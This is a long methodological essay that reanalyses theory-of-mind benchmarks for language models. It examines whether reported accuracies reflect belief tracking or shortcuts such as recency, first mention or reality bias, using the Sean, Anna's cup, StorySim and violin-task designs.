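Overall accuracy can even give a rough estimate of belief tracking. Suppose the five rules account for every answer, in shares that stay the same across the set. Belief tracking is always right and the other four are each right half the time, so if T is the tracking share:

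overall accuracy = T + (1 − T)/2

and so:

T = 2 × overall accuracy − 1

GPT-3's 74.5% corresponds to a tracking share of 0.49, and the open models' average of 56.4% corresponds to 0.13. The remaining 0.51 of GPT-3's answers and 0.87 of the average open model's could come from any mixture of reality bias, order rules and guessing. Balancing gives all three the same average score, so they can't be distinguished by that score.

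Suppose one of the insensitive models always named the last location and another always named the true one. Both would score 50%, and both would count as insensitive to what the character knew. The first would have a very large last-mention coefficient, while the second would have one near zero and negative log-odds on every passage. A researcher testing the models for a reality bias would need these coefficients and log-odds, which an average leaves out.

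A model with fairly high average accuracy can also have a large order gap. If its accuracy over both orders, A, is at least one half, the gap can be as large as 2(1 − A). A model with 74.5% accuracy could be right every time the correct answer comes last and only 49% of the time when the other location comes last, a gap of 51 points. At 56.4%, the two accuracies could be 100% and about 13%. Nobody has shown that any of these models has a gap that large, but the published averages don't rule it out.

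Kouwenhoven and colleagues rely on balancing alone. They gave their 17 models the same passages and describe the two location choices as a control for both recency and a preference for early text. Their main regression has terms for model size, type of training, what the character knows and the wording of the last sentence, but not for order of mention. They also don't report accuracy by order.

Their one conclusion about order is that recency can't explain why OLMo 2's accuracy on true-belief items falls when the last sentence contains "thinks", because the location mentions are balanced. That is correct for the fall as a whole. The 13-billion-parameter model got 9 of the 48 items right (18.8%), whereas any rule based only on order would have got 24, so something else must have pulled the model towards the start location. But all nine correct answers could still have come from the 24 passages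 that name the true location last. Accuracy would then be 37.5% in that order and zero in the other, and recency would have determined which items the model still got right.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues leave order out of their logistic regression, which models whether each answer is right or wrong. In logistic regression, omitting a variable that affects the answers tends to shrink the other coefficients towards zero, even when the design is balanced. If order affects these models' answers, the reported effects of knowledge and wording may also be somewhat too small.

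They also suggest that extra training to reason step by step might strengthen models' shortcuts, such as picking the last location. They could have tested this with their data by comparing accuracy between the two orders before and after that training.

The paper's strict score for OLMo 2 could be adapted to test for order effects. It counts an answer as correct only if the model is right with both wordings of the last sentence, and the order of mention is the same in both versions. Pairing passages that differ only in which location they name last would give a strict score for order instead. A model that tracked beliefs reliably would keep most of its accuracy under this score, while one that followed the last-mention rule would fall from 50% to zero.

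## Swapping the order of belief and reality statements

Unlike most studies that used Trott and colleagues' passages, Steele and colleagues (July 2026) report how much order matters. Many of their items are also short enough that two sentences can be swapped without changing the facts. They found that small models often follow the order of the text, but that on some questions models give the true answer far more often than any rule based on order would predict.

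### Two statements and three queries

In the items about Anna's cup ("Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."), the two sentences appear in random order, followed by one of three queries for the model to complete. The correct completion of "Anna thinks the cup is" is her belief, blue, and the correct completion of "In reality the cup is" is the actual color, red. The third query, something like "The cup is", mentions neither Anna nor reality.

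A model with a reality bias would complete all three with "red" in either order, while one that followed the last-mention rule would use whichever colour came second.

Recency can also have a larger effect in these items than in the Sean story. If Anna's belief comes first and the text ends with the belief query, "red" is 6 words before the blank and "blue" is 12. Under the earlier penalty of 0.05 per word, swapping the two sentences about the cup would change the log-odds by 0.60, twice as much as swapping the phrases about the book.

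The painting items, in which Carol sees only one of two people paint the cup, are harder because the model has to work out Carol's belief from what she saw. To test whether models do this, Steele and colleagues switched which painter Carol sees and kept the rest of the text the same. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, changed its answer to the newly seen painter's colour in 99% of cases, Qwen2.5-14B in 98.5% and Mistral-7B in 99.5%. The switch changes neither the cup's true colour nor the last colour named, so a model that relied on either would have given the same answer both times. These results are strong evidence that models of this size track beliefs.

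When the text stated the belief outright, adding a clause about what the character could see never changed the Qwen models' answers and changed Mistral-7B's in only 5% of cases.

### Small models and the last colour

Three models with about 3 billion parameters did poorly on the painting items. Steele and colleagues describe Pythia-2.8b as relying purely on recency, Qwen2.5-3B as partly relying on it, and Falcon3-3B as merely unreliable. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy of 0.87 and order gap of 0.28 imply that it was almost always right when the painter that Carol saw was mentioned last, and right a little over 70% of the time when that painter was mentioned first.

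Describing Pythia-2.8b's behaviour as "pure recency" seems too strong. Its accuracy halved when the seen painter came first, but a model that always named the last colour would have scored zero in that order. Something else, perhaps guessing, must have produced the remaining correct answers. As explained earlier, the painting items can't distinguish recency from reality bias.

As mentioned earlier, base models (those without instruction training) failed the reality query. This is better evidence of recency, because a bias towards reality would have helped them answer correctly. Without worked examples in the prompt, they failed the belief query too, and Steele and colleagues also attribute that failure to recency.

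Models with 7 billion parameters from three families solved the painting items regardless of order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. Success seems to depend on model size, although the researchers show this directly only in the Qwen family.

Larger models also handle many more statements. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper, tested several commercial models and Llama-70B on descriptions of eight objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. The models answered all 16 questions correctly. A model that always named the last colour mentioned would have got nearly all of them wrong.

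### Reality as the default

On the bare query, the models named the true colour 75% to 100% of the time. Following the last-mention rule would have produced it only about half the time. Even at 75%, order could account for at most half of the answers, because a model that named the true colour on half the queries and followed the last-mention rule on the rest would score 0.50 + 0.50/2 = 0.75.

Someone who understood the text perfectly would share this default and say "red", because people normally take a plain sentence about a cup to be about the actual cup. It would be a reality bias if a model also applied it to questions about beliefs, but these models rarely did. They answered 82% to 100% of belief queries correctly and gave the true colour at most 3% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the lowest accuracy, must therefore have named some other colour in about 15% of cases, which neither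 reality bias nor the last-mention rule predicts. The base models had worked examples in their prompts for this test, so they might answer differently without them.

The companion paper reports a similar fallback. Models read that someone believes a cup is red but might believe it is blue. When asked about the possible belief, they put 40% to 96% of the probability on red. Red in that example is the person's actual belief, which may not match the cup's real colour, so the result supports a reality bias only indirectly.

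### Scores far below chance

In other tests, models did much worse than chance. One test compared false-belief items that mentioned only one colour with items that mentioned both. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.94 with one colour and 0.28 with both.

The 0.94 accuracy is weak evidence of belief tracking, because the model could have reached it by copying the only colour in the text. It does show that the model could handle the question format, so confusion about the format doesn't explain the 0.28. Adding the true colour as a competing answer made the model fail. If the model had been following the last-mention rule, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 0.50.

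The lowest scores came from second-order questions, which ask what one person thinks another person believes. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, Ben knows it is red, and the model has to say what colour Ben thinks Anna believes it is. The right answer is blue. The text mentions both colours in random order. Base models failed this test at every size up to 32 billion parameters, and Steele and colleagues report that the models gave the true colour instead. Base Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.09.

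The bound derived earlier, 1 − 2A, turns these averages into a minimum share of true-colour answers that neither guessing nor order of mention can explain:

| Model | Test | Accuracy (A) | Minimum share (1 − 2A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | false belief, two colours | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | second-order, no worked examples | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | second-order, worked examples | 0.11 | 0.78 |
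| Qwen2.5-14B, base | second-order, worked examples | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Instruction-tuned, 3B | second-order, no worked examples | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Base Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.09, or 18 right answers on 200 items. The colour Anna believed in came last in about 100 of the items, and a last-mention rule would have got all of those right. Even if all 18 of the model's right answers came from those items, it still named the true colour in about 82 of them, although the text had mentioned that colour first.

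Because the order was random rather than exactly balanced, a model that followed either the last-mention or the first-mention rule would usually score between 0.43 and 0.57 on 200 items, not exactly 0.50. Recency may still have influenced base Qwen2.5-7B, but its effect was too weak to change most of the answers.

The 3B model's score of 0.28 is weaker evidence. This evidence depends on the two colours coming last about equally often. The score is also just above 0.25, which a model with no general preference for the truth would get if it named the last colour whenever that colour was the true one and guessed otherwise. This strategy can't explain a score of 0.09.

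The instruction-tuned 3B model's score of 0.36, which Steele and colleagues describe as near chance, is well outside the range that guessing would normally produce if it comes from 200 items, so it also suggests a bias towards the true colour. Base Qwen2.5-14B seems to combine this bias with an order rule. The researchers call its score of 0.37 order-driven, but an order rule alone would have scored about 0.50.

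### Instruction training and the prompt format

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.94 on the second-order questions, compared with 0.09 for the base version. Steele and colleagues argue that this rules out a flaw in the items, because instruction training wouldn't affect copying or a problem with the format.

The jump to 0.94 can't be credited to training alone, because the question format also changed. The tuned model succeeded when the question came as a chat message, but was near chance when it had to complete a sentence, the format in which the base model scored 0.09. Training seems to have removed most of the bias towards the true colour, and the chat format seems to account for the rest of the improvement. The base model's low score is still evidence against recency.

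### The wrong person's belief

The 0.09 could still reflect reality bias, but the model could also be reporting the wrong person's belief. Ben knows that the cup is red, so a model that reported what Ben thinks about the cup, instead of what he thinks Anna believes, would also say "red".

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. It studied questions with up to five layers of belief and found that models that answered incorrectly had often retrieved the evidence for a shorter chain of believers. "Ben thinks Anna thinks" contains the shorter chain "Ben thinks", and the evidence for that chain leads to red. The paper supports this account with causal interventions as well as patterns in the answers.

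Their results also show that much newer models than the ones Steele and colleagues tested still struggle with second-order questions. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 44.6% on second-order questions when they had to answer directly. These questions were open-ended, so the scores aren't comparable with those on a choice between two colours.

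Word order may affect even these newer models. GPT-6 Sol scored 32.5% on fourth-order questions and 36.0% on fifth-order ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 16.0% and 21.5%, although the extra layer should make the questions harder. You and colleagues suggest that the answer to a fifth-order question tends to come from one of the story's earliest events, so a model that named an early location would often be right. This tendency would be closer to a first-mention heuristic than to a recency heuristic.

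The items used by Steele and colleagues are better at detecting right answers reached by faulty reasoning than at showing why a model answers wrongly. An analysis by You and colleagues found that, for two thirds of the second-order questions in an older test, Hi-ToM, the right answer matched either the true location or the answer to a question with a shorter chain of beliefs. A model could therefore answer them correctly without following the full chain. In the cup example, the right answer, blue, matches neither. But both shortcuts give the same wrong answer, so that answer doesn't show which one the model used.

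A third colour would distinguish reality bias from reporting the wrong person's belief. Suppose the cup is red, Anna believes it is blue, and Ben mistakenly believes it is green but knows what Anna thinks. Belief tracking gives blue, reality bias gives red, and reporting the wrong person's belief gives green. Steele and colleagues wrote a three-colour version, but they used it to study activations, and base Qwen2.5-14B was the only model that handled it well enough.

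This objection applies less to the 3B model's score of 0.28. When the question is only about what Anna thinks, a model that leaves out a layer of belief answers with the cup's actual colour, which is reality bias. However, a mixture of recency and guessing could produce nearly the same score, so neither of the two low scores is decisive by itself. Together with the default on the bare query, they make a bias towards reality likely in some small and base models.

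### A model that follows position

Steele and colleagues repeated the second-order test with a moved object. One character puts an object away and leaves, a second character moves it, and the model has to say where the second character thinks the first believes the object is. The text names the two locations in random order.

GPT-4o and the models with 70 billion parameters or more made no errors. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.97, with an order gap of 0.07. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored 0.88 on the first version, but in two runs with the moved object it scored 0.57 and 0.65, with order gaps of 0.6 to 0.7.

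These figures imply that Llama was right 87% to 100% of the time in one order and 22% to 35% in the other. Reality bias produces an error in both orders, so its share can't exceed the error rate in the better order, which is at most 13%. For base Qwen2.5-7B on the first version, the share of true-colour answers that order couldn't explain was at least 82%. Llama's average accuracy is above one half, which makes the 1 − 2A bound negative and therefore uninformative, so its problem can be identified only from the gap between the two orders.

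Steele and colleagues call Llama's behaviour position-based guessing, which could mean a preference for either the first or the last location. If the gap follows the same sign convention as for the painting items, where a positive value meant better accuracy with the right answer last, Llama favoured the last-named location. If the gap gives only the size of the difference, Llama could equally have favoured the first-named location.

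On ordinary false-belief stories, a preference for the first location would make Llama look excellent, with at least 87% correct, while a preference for the last location would look like a severe reality bias.

### What worked examples change

Just four worked examples fixed the recency errors, bringing larger base models to between 0.95 and 1.00 on the belief and reality queries. The researchers worded the examples so that a model couldn't succeed by copying them. The base models could therefore keep the two colours apart, but relied on recency until the examples made the task clear.

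The examples had mixed effects on the 3-billion-parameter model. With them, it scored 0.87 on the painting items regardless of order. On the items where Anna's belief differed from reality, similar examples led it to use an order-dependent strategy and made its answers about her belief worse. Because examples can introduce an order effect as well as remove one, a study that uses them should measure the order gap again after adding them.

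On second-order questions, ordinary examples left base Qwen2.5-7B at 0.11, but a prompt that went through the reasoning brought both it and the 14B version to 1.00. A shorter prompt that supplied only two steps, Anna's belief and then Ben's view of it, worked almost as well. These results fit the idea that the models had been skipping Anna's part of the question, but they don't identify the original cause. The prompts would also help a model with a reality bias by directing it away from the cup, and a model using the last-mention rule would succeed if the steps put Anna's colour just before the answer.

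### Many items from a few templates

The two hundred items differ mainly in names, objects and colours, so the range of 0.43 to 0.57 given above allows only for chance differences between items of one kind, not for how a model would respond to a new wording. Llama's drop from 0.88 to about 0.6 suggests that wording can matter much more than those chance differences.

Results varied even between samples of items drawn from the same templates. Before studying activations, Steele and colleagues required each model to reach a minimum accuracy on both the belief and reality queries. Qwen2.5-7B met the requirement on only one of five samples, while Qwen2.5-14B met it on all five. The 7B model's published accuracies on these queries, 0.82 and 0.98, come from a sample that passed, so they probably overstate its typical accuracy.

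Steele's *Mental Spaces Corpus* (2026), a public set of similar items, partly fixes this by using several wordings for each type of context. But it is not the exact data behind the paper's results, and random order doesn't remove every shortcut in it. In some items, one sentence begins "In reality, the girl is" and gives a colour, and the query later repeats those five words. A model could find the earlier match and copy the word that followed it without understanding that the sentence was about reality. Asking for "the girl's actual colour" instead would make this shortcut harder to use.

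## Repeating, delaying and hiding mentions

Swapping the two sentences about Anna's cup moves the mention of each colour by only six words, and rewording the move of Sean's book shifts the mention of each container by three. Tests with such small changes could miss a weak preference for recent text. Other studies change the text much more, by putting dozens of events between the move a character saw and the move she missed, stating a belief a second time, or leaving out where the object went.

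### A hundred moves between six rooms

In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) varied the delay with StorySim, a program they built that takes a few fixed events and fills in the rest of a story at random. Each story in their delay experiment has eight characters, six rooms and 100 events, each a short sentence in which somebody enters a room. The model has to say where one character thinks another character is, and the stories contain no hidden object.

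The program draws the characters' names at random, so the pair might be Bob and Anne. At step 10 they are in the same room. At step 11 Anne leaves for a second room, and Bob knows which one because, under the rules in the prompt, characters who share a room can see where anyone who leaves is going. Later, out of Bob's sight, Anne moves to a third room and stays there. The right answer to "Where does Bob think Anne is?" is the second room, which corresponds to the start location in the Sean story. The third room corresponds to the true location.

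Getachew and Saparov call the number of steps between the two moves the mislead distance. The story always has 100 events, so a longer distance brings the missed move closer to the question without changing what Bob saw. At a distance of 5, Anne's last move is at step 17, and 83 events follow it. At a distance of 80, it is at step 92, and 8 events follow. Twelve students each read 50 of these stories and averaged 96%, so people can do the task at various distances.

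### What a longer distance should do

A model that gives more weight to nearby sentences should name the third room more often as the distance grows, because Anne's move there gets closer to the end while the move Bob saw stays 89 events back. The sentences have about four words each, so increasing the distance from 5 to 80 brings the move Bob missed about 300 words closer to the question. With the penalty of 0.05 per word used earlier, that would shift the log-odds by 15, compared with 0.30 for reversing the phrases in the Sean story and 0.60 for swapping the cup sentences.

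Most other rules predict no change. The table gives the accuracy of a model that follows one rule all the time:

| Rule | Room it gives | Accuracy as the distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | second | stays at 100% |
| Reality bias | third | stays at zero |
| Anne's latest place, wherever it is in the text | third | stays at zero |
| Gradual preference for nearby sentences about Anne | third, more and more often | falls |
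| Last-mention rule | whichever room the final sentence names | stays near 17% |

The last-mention rule scores about 17% because the six other characters keep moving. A story mentions each room about 17 times on average, and its final sentence is never about Anne, so the last room mentioned is right only by chance. The study therefore tests whether models answer with Anne's latest place, which requires picking out the sentences about her, rather than whether they repeat the last-named place.

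Reality bias predicts steady accuracy, but so does a strict habit of giving Anne's latest place, so steady accuracy doesn't show whether a model has a reality bias. Falling accuracy would be evidence of a gradual recency effect.

### Six models at different distances

In the current version of the paper, Getachew and Saparov tested GPT-4, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, and two sizes of Llama 4. They found no significant evidence of recency bias in any of them. On second-order questions ("Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?"), they found no correlation between distance and accuracy. On questions about one person's belief, R1's accuracy was the most clearly related to distance, but it rose with distance. GPT-4's results were similar when the characters jumped into holes in a field or joined conference calls instead of entering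 rooms.

This null result rules out a large penalty per word, but not a small one. The published error counts are out of 100 stories per distance, and the first version of the paper used nine distances from 5 to 80. If a model is right about half the time, a straight line fitted to its nine scores would estimate the total change across that range with a standard error of about five points, so a fall of ten points would be statistically significant only about half the time. A fall that small corresponds to a penalty of only about 0.001 per word. A penalty near 0.05 would have taken accuracy from well above one half to almost nothing.

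So these six models, all from early 2025 or before, have at most a slight tendency to favor the most recent sentence about a character. The paper also includes a newer model, GPT-5.4, but only in a different experiment that kept the distance at 30.

### The room where the characters first met

The errors in StorySim are more informative than the accuracy scores. Many wrong answers named no room. GPT-4 often replied that it lacked enough information, and R1 often ran out of space while reasoning. When the models named a wrong room, it was most often the first one the two characters had shared. Getachew and Saparov call this the First Common Location Heuristic.

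Neither recency nor reality bias can explain the mistake of naming the first shared room, because Anne isn't there when the story ends and her later moves are closer to the question. GPT-4 made this mistake at about the same rate at every distance. The model o3-mini did best on questions about one person's belief and worst on second-order questions, where it named the first shared room far more often than GPT-4 or R1.

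In a story with only two locations, the same habit would look like belief tracking. Sean and Anna are first together while the book is still in the box, so a model that relied on that scene would correctly answer "box". The habit can also produce the right answer by luck in StorySim. In the sample story from the first version of the paper, Bob and Anne first meet in room 2, which is also the correct answer.

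The published breakdown doesn't show how often a model named Anne's true location, because it groups those answers with every other wrong room under "other errors". Both reality bias and a latest-place rule would produce the true room, so its share of the wrong answers matters more here than overall accuracy. A share that stayed high and constant across distances would suggest reality bias or a strict latest-place rule, while one that grew with distance would suggest a gradual recency effect. The code is public, so other researchers could generate new stories and count these answers separately.

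### Why the first version reported a recency bias

The abstract of the first version, from June 2025, lists recency bias among the shortcuts that StorySim uncovered. The current abstract mentions only an over-reliance on earlier events. Citing the first version for a recency effect therefore means citing a claim its authors have since dropped.

The original claim was based on R1's results, because GPT-4, the only other model in that experiment, showed no clear pattern. R1 did better at longer distances. Getachew and Saparov had expected recency to have this effect, and they concluded that models answer more accurately when a character's mental state changes near the end of the text. But Bob's belief last changes at step 11, whatever the distance. Only Anne's unseen move comes later, and favouring her latest room would have made R1 less accurate. In the current version, the hypothesis is instead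 that recency leads models to the wrong room.

Both versions give a simpler explanation for R1's improvement, that at longer distances it less often ran out of space before answering. In one printed example, R1 lists the moves one by one, wrongly concludes that the story contradicts itself, and rechecks it until it runs out of space. Such failures lower accuracy without showing a preference for any room. Anne's stay in the right room also varies with the distance, from 6 steps at the shortest to 81 at the longest, and a longer stay might be easier for a model to find.

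### Stating a belief again

StorySim keeps repeating the names of rooms, but never in a way that bears on what Bob thinks. A small test by Steele and colleagues repeats the belief itself. They gave gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, stories that state a belief about an object's colour and then describe a repainting that conflicts with it. In terms of Anna's cup, the predictions and results are:

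| Story | Belief tracking | Last mention | Reality bias | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna believes blue, then sees the cup painted red | red | red | red | red, 0.912 |
| Anna believes blue, then misses the cup being painted red | blue | red | red | blue, 0.838 |
| Anna believes blue, sees the cup painted red, and the text again says she believes blue | blue | blue | red | blue, 1.000 |

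With 80 stories per version, the scores fit 73, 67 and 80 answers.

In the version where Anna misses the repainting, the model answered "blue" about five times in six, even though red is the last colour in the text. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't simply repeating the last colour. The result counts equally against a strong reality bias, because red is also the cup's true colour.

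Restating the belief, like ending with a reminder about Sean's box, doesn't distinguish belief tracking from the last-mention rule, because both give "blue". Steele and colleagues use this version to show that the model sometimes answers from what the text says a character believes rather than from what she saw. The result is also evidence against reality bias, since the model never gave the cup's true colour in 80 attempts.

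When Anna missed the repainting, the model gave the wrong colour 13 times. A constant reality bias would have caused about 13 errors after the restatement too, but there were none. In the earlier notation, a is 0.16 and b is 0, which would attribute all of the errors to the last-mention rule. However, the two versions differ in more than order. One states the belief twice, and the other requires the model to notice that Anna didn't see the repainting. The model may have missed that detail in 13 stories, and the restatement would then have made it irrelevant.

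All three rules predict "red" in the first row, so they can't explain the seven errors there, where the model answered "blue". The model may have favoured the first colour, or it may have given an explicit statement of belief more weight than an event.

A repetition that has nothing to do with Anna's belief would be a better test. Suppose Anna sees Ben paint a blue cup red, and the text then adds that the saucer next to it is blue. Belief tracking and reality bias both give "red", while the last-mention rule gives "blue". If Anna misses the painting and the text adds the same sentence about the saucer, only reality bias gives "red". Together, the two versions would separate all three rules, and the added sentence doesn't change what Anna believes about the cup in either one.

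Steele and colleagues give this test little weight because it covers one model and they haven't repeated it on the Qwen models they studied in detail. The test is good evidence that gpt-4o-mini doesn't follow a strict last-mention rule when the text states the belief outright, but it doesn't rule out a weaker recency effect.

### Telling some readers where the violin went

A researcher can also leave the true location out of the text instead of moving it around. Someone who doesn't know where an object is can't be drawn to its true location. Birch and Bloom used this idea with adults in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) describes the method in detail and reports seven attempts to replicate it.

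In the story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin and then rearranges the four containers, so the red one ends up where the blue one was. One group of readers is told that Denise "moves the violin to the red container", a second group is told that she moves it to the purple one, and a third is told only that she moves it to "another container". All the readers then estimate the chance that Vicki will look first in each container. Vicki should look in the blue one in every version, because she doesn't know about the move.

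This design requires four containers because, with only two, readers who learned that the violin was no longer in the blue container would know exactly where it was. Asking for percentages provides the finer measurement needed to detect a small bias in adults.

In the original study, readers who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container an average of 34%, compared with 23% among readers who didn't know where it was. They gave the blue container 59%, compared with 71% among those who didn't know. Ghrear and colleagues cite this as evidence that even people who fully understand false beliefs have trouble reasoning about them when they know the outcome.

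Later estimates of the effect are smaller. Across their seven experiments, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt put it at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half of the 0.47 in the original study. Average ratings for the red container show how much the results varied:

| What readers learned | Birch and Bloom | Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, Experiment 2 | Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, Experiment 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
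| Violin moved to "another container" | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| Violin moved to the purple container | 19% | 31% | 16% |
| Violin moved to the red container | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Containers rearranged, no mention of the violin moving | – | 29% | – |

Experiment 7 is the strongest of the seven, with about 300 people per version and four different arrangements of the containers. It found a real but modest difference of about six points. Experiment 2 raises doubts about whether knowing that the violin was in the red container caused this difference. Readers who believed the violin was in the purple container, or who had no reason to think it had moved, also rated the red container higher than readers of the "another container" version did. In the combined data from all seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container didn't significantly lower ratings of the blue container either.

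Other evidence is mixed. An online record of replications of *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* lists one attempt, a student project that failed to replicate the effect. *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* (Samuel, 2022) cites several studies that found it, including *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018), which tested about 1,300 people in three experiments. The effect in adults is probably real but small, so it is a poor benchmark for how much bias a language model should show.

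### Knowing a place and reading its name

Hiding the location has the same weakness as cutting Anna's move out of the Sean story, because both remove a fact and a mention together. A story that says the violin is in the red container uses the word "red" one more time, and later in the text, than one that says "another container". The difference in ratings between the two versions therefore combines the effect of knowing the location with the effect of the extra, later mention.

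The same problem affects studies of children. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children are as likely as older ones to pass a false belief task when they don't have to overcome the curse of knowledge. If a task avoids the curse by leaving out the object's new location, it also removes the competing answer a child might have repeated.

A third version of the story could separate the two effects by hiding where the violin went but naming the red container for some other reason. None of the violin studies described here included such a version, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose readers gave the red container 23% in the "another container" version, 30% in the new version and 34% when they knew the violin was there. Seven of the 11 points would then come from mentioning the container and four from knowing where the violin was.

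The wording of the third version needs care. If Denise dusts the red container and then moves the violin to "another container", readers will assume it isn't the red one. If she moves the violin and then dusts the red container, they may suspect that the violin is inside. Describing the new positions of all four containers avoids both problems because it doesn't single one out.

There is limited evidence on how much mentions matter to people. When Birch and Bloom named the purple container as the violin's new location, ratings for purple didn't rise significantly, although both knowing the location and the extra mention should have raised them. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt consider that comparison inconclusive because the purple ratings may have been too close to zero to show an effect. Samuel used a similar story about a ball and told only some readers which box it was now in. Readers who weren't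 told gave higher probabilities than the others did to boxes that the story never mentioned. This is consistent with the idea that naming a box draws probability away from the others, but Samuel suggests instead that people become more egocentric when they are unsure.

### The violin task with language models

Yongsatianchot adapted the violin task for language models in a workshop paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The study tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, and GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. It used 90 prompts for each of the three versions in each of these five settings, for 1,350 responses in total.

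GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% and the red container 0% in all three versions. GPT-4o-mini gave blue only 12% to 35%. GPT-4o gave blue 43% when the prompt didn't state the violin's location and about 77% when it did, the opposite of what the curse of knowledge predicts. Yongsatianchot suggests that stating the location helped GPT-4o anchor its reasoning about the character's belief.

The prompt partly solves the problem of the extra mention, because every version lists the new order of the containers as "red, green, purple, and blue" after the sentence about the violin. Hiding the location therefore doesn't change which container is mentioned last, and a strict last-mention rule would give the same answer in all three versions. Naming the location still adds one mention of that container, which could affect a model that responds to how often a word appears. GPT-5's answers didn't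 differ between versions, so neither the knowledge nor the extra mention seems to have influenced it.

However, this list also makes blue, the right answer, the last container named in the prompt. Blue is the first one named too, because the opening description begins with it. A model that followed either the last-mention or the first-mention rule would therefore score 100%. GPT-5 may well have tracked the character's belief, but its 100% score doesn't prove it. A prompt that began and ended with other colours would be a better test.

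The wrong answers are more informative for the same reason, because neither order rule can explain GPT-4o-mini's low ratings for blue.

The version that hides the location provides the best evidence about what went wrong. In it, 70% of GPT-4o's responses spread the probability over containers where the violin might actually be. Yongsatianchot found the same error in GPT-4o-mini and describes it as answering where the object could be instead of where the character believes it is. The prompt hadn't named a true location, so the models couldn't have been repeating one. They seem to have answered from the state of the world, as far as they could work it out, which points to reality bias. The destination rule is still a possible explanation, because a model that used only the last sentence in which the violin moved would get "another container" and would also rule out the blue container.

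When the prompt named the location, GPT-4o made a different mistake. Its answers were either completely right or gave 100% to the container now in the blue one's old position. In the version where the violin goes into the red container, that is also the container in the blue one's old position, so the mistake looks like reality bias. In the version where the violin goes into the purple container, reality bias would favor purple, but Yongsatianchot reports that GPT-4o's wrong answers still went to red, the container in the blue one's old position. GPT-4o therefore appears to have predicted that the character would return to the same spot in the room.

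Steele and colleagues tested the same small model, gpt-4o-mini, and found that it kept a character's belief about five times in six after an event the character missed. In the violin task, it gave the believed location 35% at most. The cup stories state the belief, while the violin story describes only where the character put the violin, so the model has to infer what she believes. The tasks also differ in the number of options and the form of the answer, so the comparison isn't exact. But a model that reliably repeats a stated belief may still answer according to the facts when it has to infer the belief.

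## Asking different questions about the same story

The tests described so far move, repeat or remove a mention in the story. A researcher can also keep the story unchanged and ask several questions about it. This works even with the usual version of the Sean story, which names the book's true location last, because a model that follows the last-mention rule will answer "basket" to every question.

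### Three questions about Sean's book

Suppose a model is asked where the book was at first, where it is now, and where Sean thinks it is. Reality bias, as defined here, affects only answers about what someone believes, so a model with that bias should still answer the first two questions correctly.

| Rule | Where was the book at first? | Where is it now? | Where does Sean think it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
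| Belief tracking | box | basket | box |
| Reality bias | box | basket | basket |
| Last mention | basket | basket | basket |
| First mention | box | box | box |

Asking "Where was the book at first?" distinguishes reality bias from the last-mention rule. Asking "Where is the book now?" reveals the first-mention rule, which gives the right answer to the other two questions.

The error rates can again be used to roughly separate reality bias from the last-mention rule. Let m be the share of stories in which the model gets the book's starting place wrong, and a the share in which it says Sean thinks the book is in its true location. Let R be the share of answers about Sean's belief that come from reality bias. If the last-mention rule produces the same share L of answers to every question, then m = L and a = R + L, so R = a − m. A model with m = 0.05 and a = 0.80 would have R = 0.75.

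The weak point is the assumption that L stays the same. A model might look up the starting place when a question asks for it directly, but use the last-named place when it can't work out what Sean knows. Its error rates would then match those of a model with a reality bias. Even without that assumption, the subtraction shows that in at least 75% of the stories, this model gave the right starting place and still got Sean's belief wrong.

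### Four questions from 2018

Psychologists ask children such control questions to check that a right answer about belief wasn't luck. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues applied the practice to question-answering software in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*. The story in which Anne moves milk from the fridge to the pantry comes from this paper, which uses four questions and three kinds of story. In the first kind, Sally sees Anne move the milk. In the second, she misses the move. In the third, she misses it but comes back after Anne has left and learns where the milk is, because the containers are transparent. Anne doesn't know that Sally has found out.

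| Question | Sally sees the move | Sally misses it | Sally misses it, then comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: "Where was the milk at the beginning?" | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: "Where is the milk really?" | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order belief: "Where will Sally look for the milk?" | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order belief: "Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?" | pantry | fridge | fridge |

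A model that always answers "pantry", the last-named place, would be right in 6 of the 12 cells, as would one that always answers "fridge". A model with a complete reality bias would be right in 9, or 75%. That average could pass for reasonable performance, and only the separate scores for each question would reveal the bias.

The systems tested in 2018 were small networks with a built-in memory store, trained on 10,000 examples. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but one network's results are still a useful warning. On stories in which Sally missed the move, the end-to-end memory network scored 94.3% on the memory question and passed the reality question, but scored 17.3% on where Sally would look. These scores fit a reality bias, but the network also passed the second-order question about the same kind of story, which a reality bias would have led it to answer incorrectly.

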